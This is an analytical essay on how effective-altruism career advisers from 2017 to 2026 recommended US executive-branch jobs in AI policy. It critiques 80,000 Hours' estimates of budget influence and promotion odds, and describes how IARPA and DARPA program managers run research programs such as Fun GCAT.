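# National-security and executive-branch routes into AI policy, as recommended before 2022

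## Who recommended government work on AI, and what they recommended

Between 2017 and 2021, several researchers and career advisers encouraged Americans worried about advanced artificial intelligence to take jobs in the executive branch of the US federal government. Most of them wrote for people in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find out what helps others most and then do it. The movement's main source of career advice is 80,000 Hours, a charity that says it aims to fix the worst skill shortages in the world's most pressing problems. It publishes guides, runs a job board and advises people one to one, so its recommendations reach people who are choosing a job.

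These advisers had in mind AI that did not exist yet. In *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* (2017), Brundage separated short-term policy issues, such as liability for driverless cars and bias in algorithms, from long-term ones, which would arise only or mostly once AI was far more capable, such as accidents with human-level systems and geopolitical instability around them. Brundage estimated that less than 10 percent of work on AI policy dealt with highly capable future systems, and warned that the "long-term" problems might arise sooner than many people expected.

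### Why government, when companies did the research

Government was not the obvious place to work on AI, because private companies did most of the leading research. Niel Bowerman of 80,000 Hours made this point in a passage that Giving Compass, a site for donors, reprinted. The passage named DeepMind and OpenAI as labs working toward artificial general intelligence, or AI that could outperform people at most economically valuable work. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centered AI, reported that new AI PhDs were equally likely to choose academia or industry in 2011, but that nearly 70 percent went to the private sector by 2020. Brundage accordingly put Google, DeepMind, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI high on the list of employers for anyone who wanted to put policy into practice.

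People recommended government work because government might matter later and few people were preparing it. Bowerman saw little evidence that governments were engaging with speculative, long-term risks. Effective altruists count that in a job's favor, since one more person should make more difference where few others are working.

The federal government had also given some encouragement. In 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) led public events on AI, including five workshops. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which coordinates science policy across the agencies, then produced the report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the result "very promising", because the report acknowledged the debate about AI risk and recommended research on longer-term capabilities.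 MIRI is a nonprofit that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, so its standards on this subject were high. The timing makes the report weaker evidence of government support, though. It came out in October 2016, three months before the Obama administration left office, and the first advice to join the government appeared the following June, under a different president.

A stronger reason was that only governments can do certain things. Jason Matheny (2017), then director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for the intelligence agencies, pointed to decisions about going to war, fielding weapons and building new technologies into critical systems. 80,000 Hours added in 2019 that it feared a "race to the bottom", in which rival developers skimp on safety to get ahead of one another, and that governments could either prevent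 such a race or help cause it. The charity's current page, *AI policy in the US government*, argues more concretely that the federal government has jurisdiction over Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and over key parts of the chip supply chain.

### How the executive branch is organized

About 2,000 people work in the Executive Office of the President, usually called the White House, and help oversee an executive branch of about three million, according to 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* (2025). Besides OSTP, the White House offices that recur in the career advice are the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president on national security and coordinates the agencies involved, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget request to Congress. Most of the executive branch's money and staff are in its fifteen departments and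 in agencies such as the National Science Foundation, which funds research.

Nearly everyone in these offices is a career civil servant, who is hired through a nonpartisan process and stays when the president changes. The president, the vice president or agency heads choose the roughly 4,000 political appointees, who normally leave with the administration. The Senior Executive Service (SES), with about 7,000 top management posts, sits between the two groups. Most of its members are federal employees who have worked their way up, but appointees may hold up to a tenth of the posts. These figures come from 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019), as revised in July 2023. In the revised article, 80,000 Hours rates appointees as likely to have the most influence over AI policy, and considers SES posts both influential and a useful step toward an appointment. Even in the White House, appointees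 make up only about a tenth of the staff, though everyone there has to advance the administration's policies whatever their own views.

An organization chart hides another division, by kind of work. Mauricio Baker, in *Takeaways on US Policy Careers (Part 1)* (2021), describes three worlds that overlap:

- **National security** covers war and counterterrorism. The Department of Defense and the NSC belong here.
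- **The intelligence community** is a group of about 17 agencies, including the CIA, that collect and analyze information.
- **Research funding** runs through bodies such as the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy.

Defense, intelligence and research funding overlap heavily. The Department of Defense contains much of the intelligence community and receives about half of the federal research budget. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is a military agency that funds high-risk research on breakthrough technologies. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does the same for intelligence.

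Advice to "work in government" is of little use to someone choosing a job unless it names the office, because offices differ in culture, powers and entry requirements. Baker reports that some national-security offices move from crisis to crisis and that some have a reputation for hawkish, zero-sum thinking, while parts of the research world are slower and more academic. Baker also notes that OSTP controls little funding, so it is a poor place to seek money for pandemic preparedness. Most national-security jobs require a security clearance, an official finding that a person may see classified information.

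### Six texts, 2017 to 2021

The first guide, which Brundage wrote in June 2017, says it was "not clear where in government" research on long-term AI policy belonged, although Brundage had worked at the US Department of Energy (Brundage 2024, *FAQs and general advice on AI policy*). Its examples include IARPA, DARPA, OSTP and the Office of Net Assessment, a Pentagon office that studies security problems decades ahead. It also mentions agencies that shape which research gets money, including the National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research. Brundage, a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a center that studied very large risks to humanity, explained the guide in a companion podcast, 80,000 Hours' *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*.

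Brundage was even vaguer about carrying out policy than about researching it, listing the NSC and OSTP alongside Congress, the United Nations, the European Commission and the leading companies. Brundage advised people to build career capital (skills, credentials and contacts that help in later jobs), aim for steadily more senior posts, and move when political change favored a different agency. Brundage thought it would probably be years before carrying out long-term policy became critical, which left time to find out where to work.

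Matheny's talk, dated the same month, gave a government insider's view and was far more definite. Matheny trained for architecture but moved to global health after reading a World Bank report on how cheaply lives could be saved, then turned to engineered diseases in 2002, when scientists first built a virus from scratch. That led to a broader interest in emerging technologies and then to IARPA, where the plan was to steer money to researchers Matheny considered smarter. The talk covered global health and animal welfare as well as catastrophic risks, so its long list of offices wasn't specific to AI. The list included the NSC, OSTP, OMB, the Office of Net Assessment, DARPA, IARPA, the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, and bodies that deal with nuclear and biological weapons.

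Matheny also described the job of a program manager at IARPA or DARPA, who designs a research program and picks the outside teams to fund. Program managers were typically in their thirties, stayed no more than about five years, and had wide freedom over how to spend the budget. Matheny told listeners that two or five years in such a job could be enough to do a lot of good. Matheny had first-hand knowledge that Brundage lacked, but was also an agency head with posts to fill, and ended the talk by inviting listeners to get in touch "because I really need the help."

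Two years later, Bowerman, whom 80,000 Hours had hired as its in-house specialist on AI policy careers, wrote *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy* (2019). According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, Bowerman consulted three senior government officials, three federal employees working on science and technology, three congressional staffers, several outside advisers to government, and researchers at AI labs and universities. Bowerman concluded that there was room for hundreds of people to build expertise, and that the path was "high-risk, high-reward", with a real chance of achieving little. Bowerman thought it best suited thoughtful Americans, especially those who could get into a top graduate school in law, policy, international relations or machine learning.

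The article now online as *Working in US AI policy* differs in important respects from the 2019 version. Its list of recommended offices includes the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which did not exist until 2022, so the list isn't evidence of what Bowerman recommended in 2019.

The interviews matter because the authors were otherwise a small circle who read each other's drafts, so the agreement between their texts partly reflects shared discussion. Brundage thanked seventeen people by name for feedback, including Bowerman and Benjamin Todd. The acknowledgments in the current version of Bowerman's article include nine of those seventeen, as well as Brundage.

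In late 2020, between Joe Biden's election and inauguration, an anonymous civil servant from outside that circle posted a guide to presidential appointments on the Effective Altruism Forum. The author had worked for about ten years at a cabinet-level agency and offered to connect job seekers with people who could recommend them. AI was only one of the causes the post mentioned. Bowerman's summary had discussed government in general, while this guide described the tradeoff of becoming an appointee: appointees get closer to decisions, but they can lose their jobs at any time and will probably have few opportunities under the other party. The author stayed anonymous after being advised that anything a candidate publishes may come up during vetting. Some readers balked at sending their details to a stranger until someone who knew the author's real name vouched for the offer.

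Baker's notes followed in 2021 in two parts, the first on how policy work operates and the second on career advice. They record what about a dozen policy professionals, only three of whom worked in the executive branch, told a summer speaker series. The notes are hard to check because nobody recorded the sessions, and Baker removed identifying details, mixed in other material and warned of possible mishearings. They are more useful for understanding how offices work than for choosing which one to join, and they also cover Congress, think tanks, journalism and ballot campaigns. Meissner and Baker (2022), in *US Policy Careers Speaker Series*, announced another round of talks the next summer.

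The last of the six is the shortest on government and the most specific. In November 2021 Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, posted the charity's review of careers in long-term AI policy, *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation* (Todd, 2021). It covered jobs in government, AI labs, US think tanks, Chinese think tanks, academic institutes and party politics. Within government, it named OSTP, the NSC, the Office of the Secretary of Defense (where the Pentagon's senior civilians work), DARPA, IARPA and the "Joint AI Research Center". The correct name of the last was the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, or JAIC. The error is a little misleading for readers who wanted to do research, because OSTP (2019) described the center's purpose as translating AI research into use.

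### How the list of offices changed

The table compares the texts that give lists and adds the 2023 revision of Bowerman's article as a later reference point. Matheny's column covers catastrophic risks and research funding in general.

| Office | Brundage, 2017 | Matheny, 2017 | Todd, 2021 | 80,000 Hours, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSTP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NSC | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
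| OMB | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| DARPA and IARPA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Office of Net Assessment | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense | Its policy office, for autonomous weapons | No | Yes | One policy office within it |
| Pentagon's central AI office | Not yet founded | Not yet founded | JAIC, misnamed | CDAO |
| National Science Foundation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Department of Commerce | No | No | No | Yes |

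The recommendations consistently include OSTP, the NSC, DARPA and IARPA. Brundage had suggested them tentatively, and by 2021 Todd was presenting jobs there as top positions to work toward, without saying what had resolved the earlier uncertainty.

The biggest gap in the three earlier lists appears to be the Department of Commerce, which none of them includes. *The US AI policy landscape* now gives two of its offices as examples of what agencies can do about AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of sensitive technology, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates the capabilities of American and foreign AI systems. A reader who strictly followed the earlier lists would have prepared for work at the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies or the White House instead.

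Newer guides have replaced these texts. BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety, had recommended both Bowerman's article and Baker's notes in its reading list *US AI policy careers*, but since September 2025 the list has pointed readers to a separate site, Emerging Tech Policy Careers, as a better alternative. The latest advice from 80,000 Hours is in some ways closer to Brundage's than to Todd's. Its *Many AI policy careers won't matter* (2026) advises readers to prepare for short, unpredictable periods when policy can change, and to stay flexible instead of working toward a single narrow goal.

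## Deciding whether a government career is worth it

The advisers defended government work mainly on the basis of expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a job that will probably achieve nothing can still be better than a safe one if it has a small chance of achieving something enormous. The size of the federal government makes an effect that large plausible. In its 2023 revision of Bowerman's article, 80,000 Hours put the federal budget at about $6.4 trillion a year, roughly the combined annual revenue of the world's 19 largest companies.

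It's harder to say how much of that a single official can influence, how likely a newcomer is to become such an official, and whether the newcomer would make better decisions than whoever would otherwise have the job. 80,000 Hours estimated the size of the influence and the odds of getting it, but not the quality of the decisions.

### How much money an official oversees

Most federal spending goes to programs such as Social Security and Medicare, which officials have little freedom to change. 80,000 Hours therefore divided only the discretionary budget, the part that Congress sets each year, by the number of people at each level of government. The last column below repeats the division with the total from the article's main text.

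| Group | People | Published figure per person | Recomputed on $1.2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All federal employees except postal workers | 2.3 million | $700,000 | $520,000 |
| Federal employees in Washington, DC | 370,000 | $4.6 million | $3.2 million |
| SES members and political appointees | 12,000 | $142 million | $100 million |
| Political appointees | 4,000 | $425 million | $300 million |

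The main text puts the discretionary budget at $1.2 trillion, but the published figures are consistent only with $1.7 trillion, which a footnote gives as the amount for 2022. Whoever revised the article seems to have updated the table but missed the sentence above it. Every figure is therefore about 40 percent higher than the stated total would give, which hardly matters for an estimate this rough.

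The headcount of 12,000 doesn't match the article's other figures. About 7,000 SES posts and 4,000 appointees make at most 11,000 people, and fewer because some appointees hold SES posts. The 12,000 may come from older data. OPM, the government's personnel office, counted 7,095 career and 650 noncareer SES members in fiscal 2018, and adding 4,000 appointees brings the total close to 12,000. The SES has since shrunk to 6,647 members as of April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Senior Executive Service* (2026). The first row's figure of 2.3 million civilian employees still matches the 2025 figure from the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, which follows federal finances.

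Double counting is the more serious problem, and 80,000 Hours admits to it. Each row assigns the whole discretionary budget to a different group. The money behind the average appointee's $425 million is counted again in the rows for the SES, Washington staff and all employees, although these people can't all decide how to spend it. For that reason, 80,000 Hours calls the figures more of an upper bound on each group's average influence. It also guesses that the method greatly overstates the influence of junior people and understates that of senior ones. The guess about senior people can only be right for those at the very top, because 4,000 appointees can't control more than the entire budget between them, so their average can't exceed $425 million.

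An average also hides how unevenly the money is spread. The Department of Defense has a budget of more than $800 billion, close to half of the $1.7 trillion, so an appointee in a small science office oversees far less than the table suggests. Little of the money is related to AI. *The US AI policy landscape* gives three examples from 2024: about $11 billion for autonomous military applications, $1 billion for AI-enabled supercomputing and $69 million for national AI research institutes. These aren't all of federal AI spending, but together they come to less than 1 percent of the discretionary budget.

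### What influence over a budget is worth

In the 2017 talk, Matheny applied the same reasoning to a single decision, saying that fairly junior people at OMB often influence decisions worth billions of dollars. Someone with a 10 percent chance of affecting a $10 billion decision influences $1 billion in expectation.

The multiplication is correct, but the result is an amount of money influenced, which is a different quantity from the good done. To get from one to the other, a person deciding on a career needs something like this:

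*expected good = chance of changing the decision × money moved × (value of a dollar in its new use − value of a dollar in its old use)*

Suppose the junior official does have a 10 percent chance of changing the decision, success would redirect 1 percent of the $10 billion, and the new use is a tenth more valuable than the old one. The expected gain is then 10 percent of $100 million, times a tenth, or $1 million. That is a thousandth of the figure in Matheny's example, but it would still be a fine return on a few weeks of one person's work, especially if such decisions come up every year. These inputs are invented, and someone who expects to move more of the money, or to find a much better use for it, will get a much larger answer. If the new use is worse than the old one, the change does harm, and a bigger budget increases that harm.

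Matheny suggested that the expected value of being an agency director, who can steer hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, would be large even if the money did only 10 percent as much good as money spent outside a bureaucracy. That discount accounts for waste, but not for the fact that a different director might have funded many of the same projects.

80,000 Hours also compares government work with earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. It argues that competition for well-paid jobs is fierce because nearly everyone would like more money, while few people have a strong personal motive to influence a government budget. A talented person should therefore be able to influence more dollars in government than they could earn. 80,000 Hours concedes that government money is less flexible than a donor's, but thinks the advantage remains.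 That seems plausible for the amount of money, but the size of the advantage again depends on how much the official improves the way the money is used, which the comparison leaves out.

Budgets can also understate what an official does. 80,000 Hours notes that negotiating an agreement to avoid a race to the bottom on AI safety would cost the government very little. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, told Statecraft, a newsletter about how government works, that OSTP has no formal power and no control over any budget. A job there would be worth nothing by the table's method, even though White House offices can steer agencies that do have money.

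More direct evidence comes from the federal employees whom 80,000 Hours interviewed. Most of those at middle and senior levels could name a large positive effect they'd had, such as starting a program worth tens of millions of dollars, saving the public hundreds of millions, or moving billions to something that might do more good. 80,000 Hours couldn't vet the stories and concluded only that such officials *feel* influential. The employees also said that they more often did good by stopping an unintentionally harmful policy than by making something remarkable happen. Governments produce plenty of bad proposals, so this makes a useful career easier to imagine, but outsiders find this kind of success the hardest to check.

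### The odds of reaching a senior post

If senior people hold most of the influence, the value of entering government depends on the chance of becoming one. 80,000 Hours estimated that chance using a model it called very simplistic, which assumes that the SES recruits only from federal employees in Washington. It concluded from this model that an employee can expect to spend 6 percent of their career in the SES.

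The article doesn't show the calculation in its text or notes, and a reader can't reproduce it from the article's other numbers. If all Washington employees have the same prospects and staffing stays constant, the average share of a career spent in the SES should equal the share of employees in the SES at any one time. Dividing about 7,000 posts by 370,000 employees gives 1.9 percent. Using the table's figure of 12,000, which includes political appointees, raises this only to 3.2 percent. Getting 6 percent from 7,000 posts would require a pool of about 117,000 people. Perhaps the original calculation counted only professional staff, but that's a guess.

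Even 1.9 percent is a little high because of the assumption about Washington. Since 1998, about seven in ten career SES members have worked in the Washington area, according to the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce. Counting only those posts lowers the share to about 1.3 percent.

The error matters less than it first seems to. Nobody spends a whole career in the SES, so the chance of ever getting in must be higher than the average share of a career spent there. If those who reach the SES spend the last ten years of a 40-year career in it, an average share of 1.9 percent implies that about 7.6 percent of employees get in at some point, and a share of 1.3 percent implies about 5 percent. 80,000 Hours guessed that its average reader had a better than 6 percent chance of promotion into the SES, which could well be right even though the number it was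 based on seems to be wrong by a factor of three. All of this assumes that people stay in government, and anyone who leaves after five years has a much smaller chance.

80,000 Hours also thought its readers would do better than the average employee, particularly those from top law and policy schools. It had collected no data on this and relied on what people in Washington commonly believe. One interviewee said that colleagues of Yale Law graduates sometimes joke awkwardly that they will probably be working for them one day. 80,000 Hours compared this with its own estimate that Harvard and Yale law graduates who run for Congress have between a 1 in 12 and a 1 in 8 chance of winning a seat. Elite graduates probably do have an edge, but winning an election and getting promoted depend on different things, so the estimate doesn't show how large that edge is inside an agency.

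### Whether 200 people should try

80,000 Hours also estimated how many people should enter the field. It judged that at least 20 senior offices were likely to be involved in AI policy, and that it would be valuable to have at least 20 senior people who understood advanced AI. If a typical entrant has about a 10 percent chance of reaching a senior role, perhaps 200 people should try.

The 10 percent is an assumption, and the number of entrants needed depends on it. At 5 percent the field would need 400 entrants, and at 2 percent it would need 1,000. Given the calculation above, 10 percent looks a bit optimistic for an average Washington employee and reasonable for a well-qualified one, if any senior post counts.

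But the senior post has to involve AI, and according to the article's own notes, very few of the 4,000 appointed positions do. If twenty people were spread at random among 12,000 senior posts, almost all of them would be working on something else. Entrants can aim for the right offices, and the advisers drew up lists to help them do so. Still, the chance of reaching one of about 20 particular offices must be lower than the chance of reaching the senior ranks at all.

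If each of 200 people has a 10 percent chance of becoming senior, about 20 will do so at some point, but they may not be senior at the same time. If they enter in different years and each holds a senior post for a quarter of a career, only about five will be in senior posts at any one time, and keeping 20 there would take around 800 entrants. A single cohort that rose together would overlap more, but its influence would depend on the important decisions being made while its members were senior.

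With these corrections, each entrant is less likely to end up in a post that matters than the 10 percent suggests. They don't show that 200 was too many, and if anything they push the number up. 80,000 Hours itself cautions that an ideal headcount ignores what those people could have done instead, and that each extra expert adds less than the one before. In 2023 it believed the field was still far from the point where another entrant wouldn't be worth it.

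### Why the likeliest result is a small one

80,000 Hours called the career a big, low-probability bet. It said that the median person working on AI policy would have little social impact, and advised against the career for anyone who would find that demotivating. It judged the odds by listing what has to go right.

For a government career to be worth it, the official has to be in the right place when a decision comes up and have the foresight and expertise to use the opportunity well. The other conditions are beyond one person's control. AI must have major upsides or downsides. Getting rival developers and countries to cooperate has to be possible, but not so easy that it would happen on its own. There also have to be critical junctures, when a choice sets the course for a long time afterward.

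80,000 Hours attached no probabilities to these five conditions. If each had a 50 percent chance of holding, independent of the others, the chance of all five holding would be about 3 percent. At 70 percent each, it would be about 17 percent. Few people in late 2026 would dispute that AI has large potential upsides and downsides, so that condition is now more likely to hold. It is more doubtful that critical junctures exist. As 80,000 Hours says, the industrial revolution looks like a good candidate for one, yet a smart and motivated person alive at the time would probably have struggled to make it go better in the long run.

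Being in the right place is perhaps the condition that a career planner can do most about, but planning for it requires predicting, years in advance, which agencies will gain jurisdiction over AI. This is hard, and the advisers' own early lists all missed the Department of Commerce. As a partial remedy, 80,000 Hours suggested becoming someone whose opinion people seek out, so as to be consulted whichever part of government makes the decision.

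In the same article, 80,000 Hours said it didn't know how much better an official who cared about AI's long-term effects would decide than a typical talented colleague. The budget argument leaves this factor out. If the difference is small, reaching a senior post achieves little for AI safety, however large the budget that comes with it.

### Taking a job at an AI company instead

Even in an article in favor of government careers, 80,000 Hours generally recommended an AI policy job at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Intel or OpenAI over a similarly senior one in Washington. It also ranked work at a top AI company first among early-career routes.

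It thought that the leading companies would matter more to AI's development in the near term, and that a senior person at a company had more influence because there were fewer senior people there than in government. A company employee would also learn more about AI and be less likely to spend years on unrelated issues in order to advance. Moving from a company into government looked fairly easy, so starting at a company kept the government option open.

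The last of those reasons matters most. If switching is easy, people give up little by starting at a company and moving into government later. 80,000 Hours thought switching would be relatively easy, but gave no figures on how many people had done it. It also said that its reasons counted against working in government *today* and could stop applying if the government took a more active role in AI.

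### Baker's case for better odds

Baker quoted the warning about low-probability bets in *Takeaways on US Policy Careers (Part 1)* and disagreed with part of it. Baker accepted that a policy job might produce nothing for months or years, but expected people who are very well suited to the work to have several huge wins over a whole career, because they "repeatedly put themselves into the right time and place" instead of waiting to find themselves there.

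According to Baker's speakers, most policy work barely changes what would have happened without it, and a few unusual moves account for nearly all of the value. Those moves are rarely obvious, and people in fast-paced jobs miss them unless they set aside time to ask what good things won't happen without them. If that's right, a person's habits matter more, and luck less, than 80,000 Hours thought.

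The evidence is anecdotal. Two of the three speakers from the executive branch discussed their impact. One had been doing the work for less than a year and didn't claim much direct effect yet. The other had served for several years and counted about six moments that would each have justified the career. A speaker from outside the executive branch had, in Baker's judgment, very plausibly secured billions of dollars for an important cause within a few months. Another argued that there was a real chance they had swung a very influential election.

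Baker warned of significant selection effects, having been more likely to meet, hear about and remember people with unusually successful careers. Baker thought this mainly weakened the evidence from executive-branch officials, and that the stories of the billions and the election still made a strong case because neither speaker had been invited for those stories. That only partly answers the worry, since people invited to speak about impactful careers have usually done well at something, even if the organizer doesn't know their best story in advance. The two anecdotes Baker considered strongest also don't seem to come from the executive branch. The person who may have swung an election was apparently a data scientist advising on one party's campaign ads. For someone considering a job in an agency or at the White House, Baker's case for repeated wins depends on one official's account of their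 own career.

Baker and 80,000 Hours may disagree less than it seems, because they describe different people. 80,000 Hours was estimating the result for the median entrant, and Baker for someone who fits the work very well. Both could be right if a small minority of entrants achieves most of the group's results. But applicants don't know beforehand whether they will be in that minority. As a fairly low-commitment test, Baker suggests spending some time at a Washington think tank among people who have served in government, and seeing how the policy process works from there.

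### How the case had changed by 2026

80,000 Hours still recommends government work on AI to people who are suited to it, but for somewhat different reasons. In 2023 it said it was uncertain how involved the government would eventually be in AI. By November 2025, in *The US AI policy landscape*, it thought the US government might be the most important single actor in AI's development. Its preference for AI companies has also faded. Its 2026 profile of government careers lists jobs at AI companies with technical degrees, courses and fellowships as ways to prove one's expertise, and doesn't rank those jobs above government work.

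The newer advice also assumes there is much less time to prepare. *The US AI policy landscape* bases its case on "policy windows," the brief periods when policy can change. For example, Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance, about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The guide advises people who expect the key decisions on AI within three to five years to consider short or part-time master's programs, fellowships and congressional jobs. It also says that PhDs generally aren't worth the time for a policy career. 80,000 Hours, which was still recommending law degrees from Yale or Harvard in 2023, also warned against long prerequisites in its February 2026 newsletter.

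Much of the earlier arithmetic is less useful over a shorter horizon. The odds of joining the SES at some point in 40 years mean little to a person who expects the decisive moment within five. Baker's reply is also weaker, since Baker promised large wins over a whole career and conceded that the first years might bring none. *The US AI policy landscape* offers some reassurance, saying that people more often overestimate than underestimate how long they'd need to become useful in AI policy.

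The argument also depends less on seniority now. The 2026 profile says that people in relatively junior roles can make a big difference, because decision-makers defer to agency experts and congressional staff. It also says that carrying out a policy well is often harder than thinking of it, and gives the opioid crisis as an example. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018 that dealt mainly with prescriptions, while illegally made fentanyl was driving a rise in deaths that continued through 2022. An official who notices such a mismatch early could do a great deal of good without controlling any budget. This explains how one employee matters more convincingly than dividing $1.7 trillion by a headcount does, though it's no easier to turn into a probability.

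80,000 Hours still generally advises against a low-level civil service post as a first step, because reaching a senior one usually takes a long time. Congress and state governments have therefore become stronger alternatives to the executive branch. A good congressional staffer may go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years, and states often act faster than the federal government, although Congress can override their laws.

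The older argument that a government career is worthwhile even for people who never influence AI policy is now clearly weaker. 80,000 Hours called government a good default option in 2023 because such people would still gain useful skills, a respected employer on their résumé and the chance to work on other serious problems. Those benefits remain, but the 2026 profile warns of low job security, high turnover and burnout. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, counted nearly 140,000 federal workers, about one in sixteen, who took the administration's offers in 2025 to stop work on full pay and then leave.

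## Choosing a research-funding post: IARPA and DARPA

Program managers at IARPA and DARPA are the clearest exception to the pattern that influence over federal money usually comes late in a career. Matheny said in 2017 that a scientist in their thirties can come from a laboratory and manage several tens of millions of dollars without first spending decades working toward the SES. In Trajectory Magazine's *Quantum Leaps*, Matheny said that joining IARPA had multiplied one person's research effort "by a factor of 100".

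Both agencies use the same model, which Matheny described in Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future*. They hire managers for their ideas, have research teams compete on common measures, and stop paying teams that aren't succeeding. Matheny estimates that the intelligence agencies IARPA serves are perhaps a tenth the size of the Defense Department. An intelligence agency may need only one copy of a device, or five, so IARPA can fund things that nobody could mass-produce. It has also had more freedom than its sister agencies to study human judgment.

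### Getting a program approved

Candidates propose a program as part of their application. IARPA asks for a two-page proposal. At DARPA's Information Innovation Office, staff first discuss ideas with a candidate and then ask for a pitch of one or two short paragraphs, according to the *I2O Proposers Q&A* (2024). Both agencies use the questions that George Heilmeier, a former DARPA director, devised for judging research: what the program would do, how people do it today, what is new, who would care, what the risks are, how much it would cost and how long it would take. Candidates must also name the "midterm and final exams" that would show whether the program was working.

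After joining, the manager develops a full proposal by reviewing the literature and talking to intelligence agencies that might use the results. Rob Rahmer, who was successively a contractor, program manager and office director at IARPA, described this process in the agency's podcast episode *High-Risk/High-Payoff Part 1*. He wanted managers to find some experts who thought the idea impossible and others who thought they were already doing it, because the truth usually lay in between. If DARPA turned out to have done the work recently, development stopped. If an idea needs a trial first, IARPA can pay for a "seedling", a study of nine to twelve months that helps it decide whether a full program is worthwhile (Federal Times, *IARPA funding brings ideas from disbelief to doubt*, 2016).

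The proposal then goes through several rounds of criticism, starting with the office director. Matheny described the process as a cross between a dissertation defense and a pitch to a venture capitalist. If IARPA's director approves, the manager gets a budget. Matheny told Statecraft that managers receive very little training or supervision and are judged mainly on whether they win approval for a program. This rewards managers more directly for a persuasive proposal than for a good result, which may come only as the manager is leaving.

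The process also excludes some good ideas. The agencies look for problems with roughly a 5 to 50 percent chance of success. Matheny regretted that they tend to pass over easy but neglected problems, since policymakers should most want low-risk, high-reward research. The agencies could therefore reject a cheap solution to a neglected AI safety problem even if it were the best available use of the money.

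### Choosing teams and testing their work

Once the program has a budget, the manager publishes a call for proposals and chooses the winners, alone or with a small panel. Universities, companies and other outside organizations do the research. Before the call goes out, researchers can comment on the idea at a conference called a Proposers' Day.

The manager also sets numerical targets for the teams. In an IARPA program for detecting genetically engineered organisms, the targets allowed a test to wrongly flag at most 1 percent of natural organisms (99 percent specificity) and miss at most 10 percent of engineered ones (90 percent sensitivity), according to Berkeley Lab's *Researchers Aid in Quest to Identify Genetically Engineered Organisms* (2023). Four techniques reached the program's final phase.

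Choosing such targets takes judgment. If only one sample in a thousand is engineered, a test that just meets both targets will raise about eleven false alarms for each engineered sample it catches. An analyst with time to follow up on each alarm might accept that rate, but someone screening thousands of samples a day might not.

Independent testers, often from national laboratories or federally funded research centers, check the results. Rahmer estimated that testing takes between a quarter and a third of the money. IARPA reviews each program every six months, and Matheny said the agencies usually have some disciplined way to end funding for failing teams each year.

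Managers have to apply the same standard to their own ideas. Rahmer's program, CAUSE, tried to predict cyberattacks. It lost some of the data used to check its forecasts, and some results were already below target. Rahmer recommended ending it, and recalled that Matheny, by then IARPA's director, respected the decision.

IARPA has no operational mission, according to its *About Us*, so it hands its results to other intelligence agencies. Even a program that meets its targets therefore needs an agency to use its results. Katherine Marsh, who became director around the end of 2019, wanted those agencies' support before a program began. If a system fails as a whole, an agency may still want one of its components, and the test results help the agency judge which components work.

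Managers leave after three to five years, about the length of one program. DARPA puts an expiration date on managers' badges, and its Information Innovation Office replaces roughly a quarter of its people each year, which implies an average stay of about four years. The turnover brings in new ideas, but it also means managers inherit programs they didn't design. Rahmer took over one from Matheny, and several more after IARPA moved from College Park, Maryland, to Bethesda in 2019 and lost staff to the longer commute.

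A manager therefore has the most freedom early, when choosing the problem, targets and teams. Later, test results leave less room for personal judgment, and other agencies decide whether to use what the program produced.

### What $50 million bought: Fun GCAT

Fun GCAT, short for Functional Genomic and Computational Assessment of Threats, shows what one manager could do with that freedom. Some companies make DNA to order, and a customer could order parts of a dangerous virus. Screeners looked for matches with known dangerous sequences, which worked poorly on short pieces and heavily engineered genes. Fun GCAT paid for software to determine what organism each sequence comes from, what it does and how dangerous it is.

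Matheny said in 2017 that the program's manager, the biologist John Julias, had more than $50 million to spend, and that a quarter of such money goes to testing and evaluation. A budget of $50 million would therefore leave $37.5 million for research, an average of $7.5 million for each of the five lead contractors listed in IARPA's *Fun GCAT*. If testing took a third, the average would fall to about $6.7 million.

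Contract announcements roughly match this estimate. Intelligence Community News reported in 2017 that Signature Science, one of the five, had won a $2.9 million contract. The same outlet's *Signature Science wins IARPA Fun GCAT Phase 3 funding* put the third phase at $1.9 million. If the value of the second phase fell between those two amounts, the company received $6.7 million to $7.7 million in all.

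IARPA planned to run the program from April 2017 to October 2020, according to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts BAA for Functional Genomic and Computational Assessment of Threats*. It ran from June 2017 to September 2022. Over that time, $50 million is about $9.5 million a year, or twice the $4.6 million that 80,000 Hours assigned to the average federal employee in Washington. Julias had a large say over the money, unlike that average employee.

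IARPA reports that the program achieved a 500-fold gain in computing efficiency and stable performance on sequences shorter than 50 base pairs, the units of DNA. Palya and Nelson (2026), in *ADAPT*, credit the program with three screening tools and new descriptions of what dangerous genes do. They say these advances allowed official and industry guidance to shorten the stretches screened from 200 base pairs to 50. Screening shorter stretches makes it harder to evade detection by splitting an order into small fragments. Palya and Nelson want a government to fund a successor program at $65 million to $80 million, so they have some reason to stress both the first program's success and what it left undone.

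Later tests support the claim that screening now works well on known threats. The US standards agency NIST sent screening developers a set of sequences without revealing which were dangerous. Every tool exceeded 95 percent sensitivity and 97 percent accuracy, according to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*.

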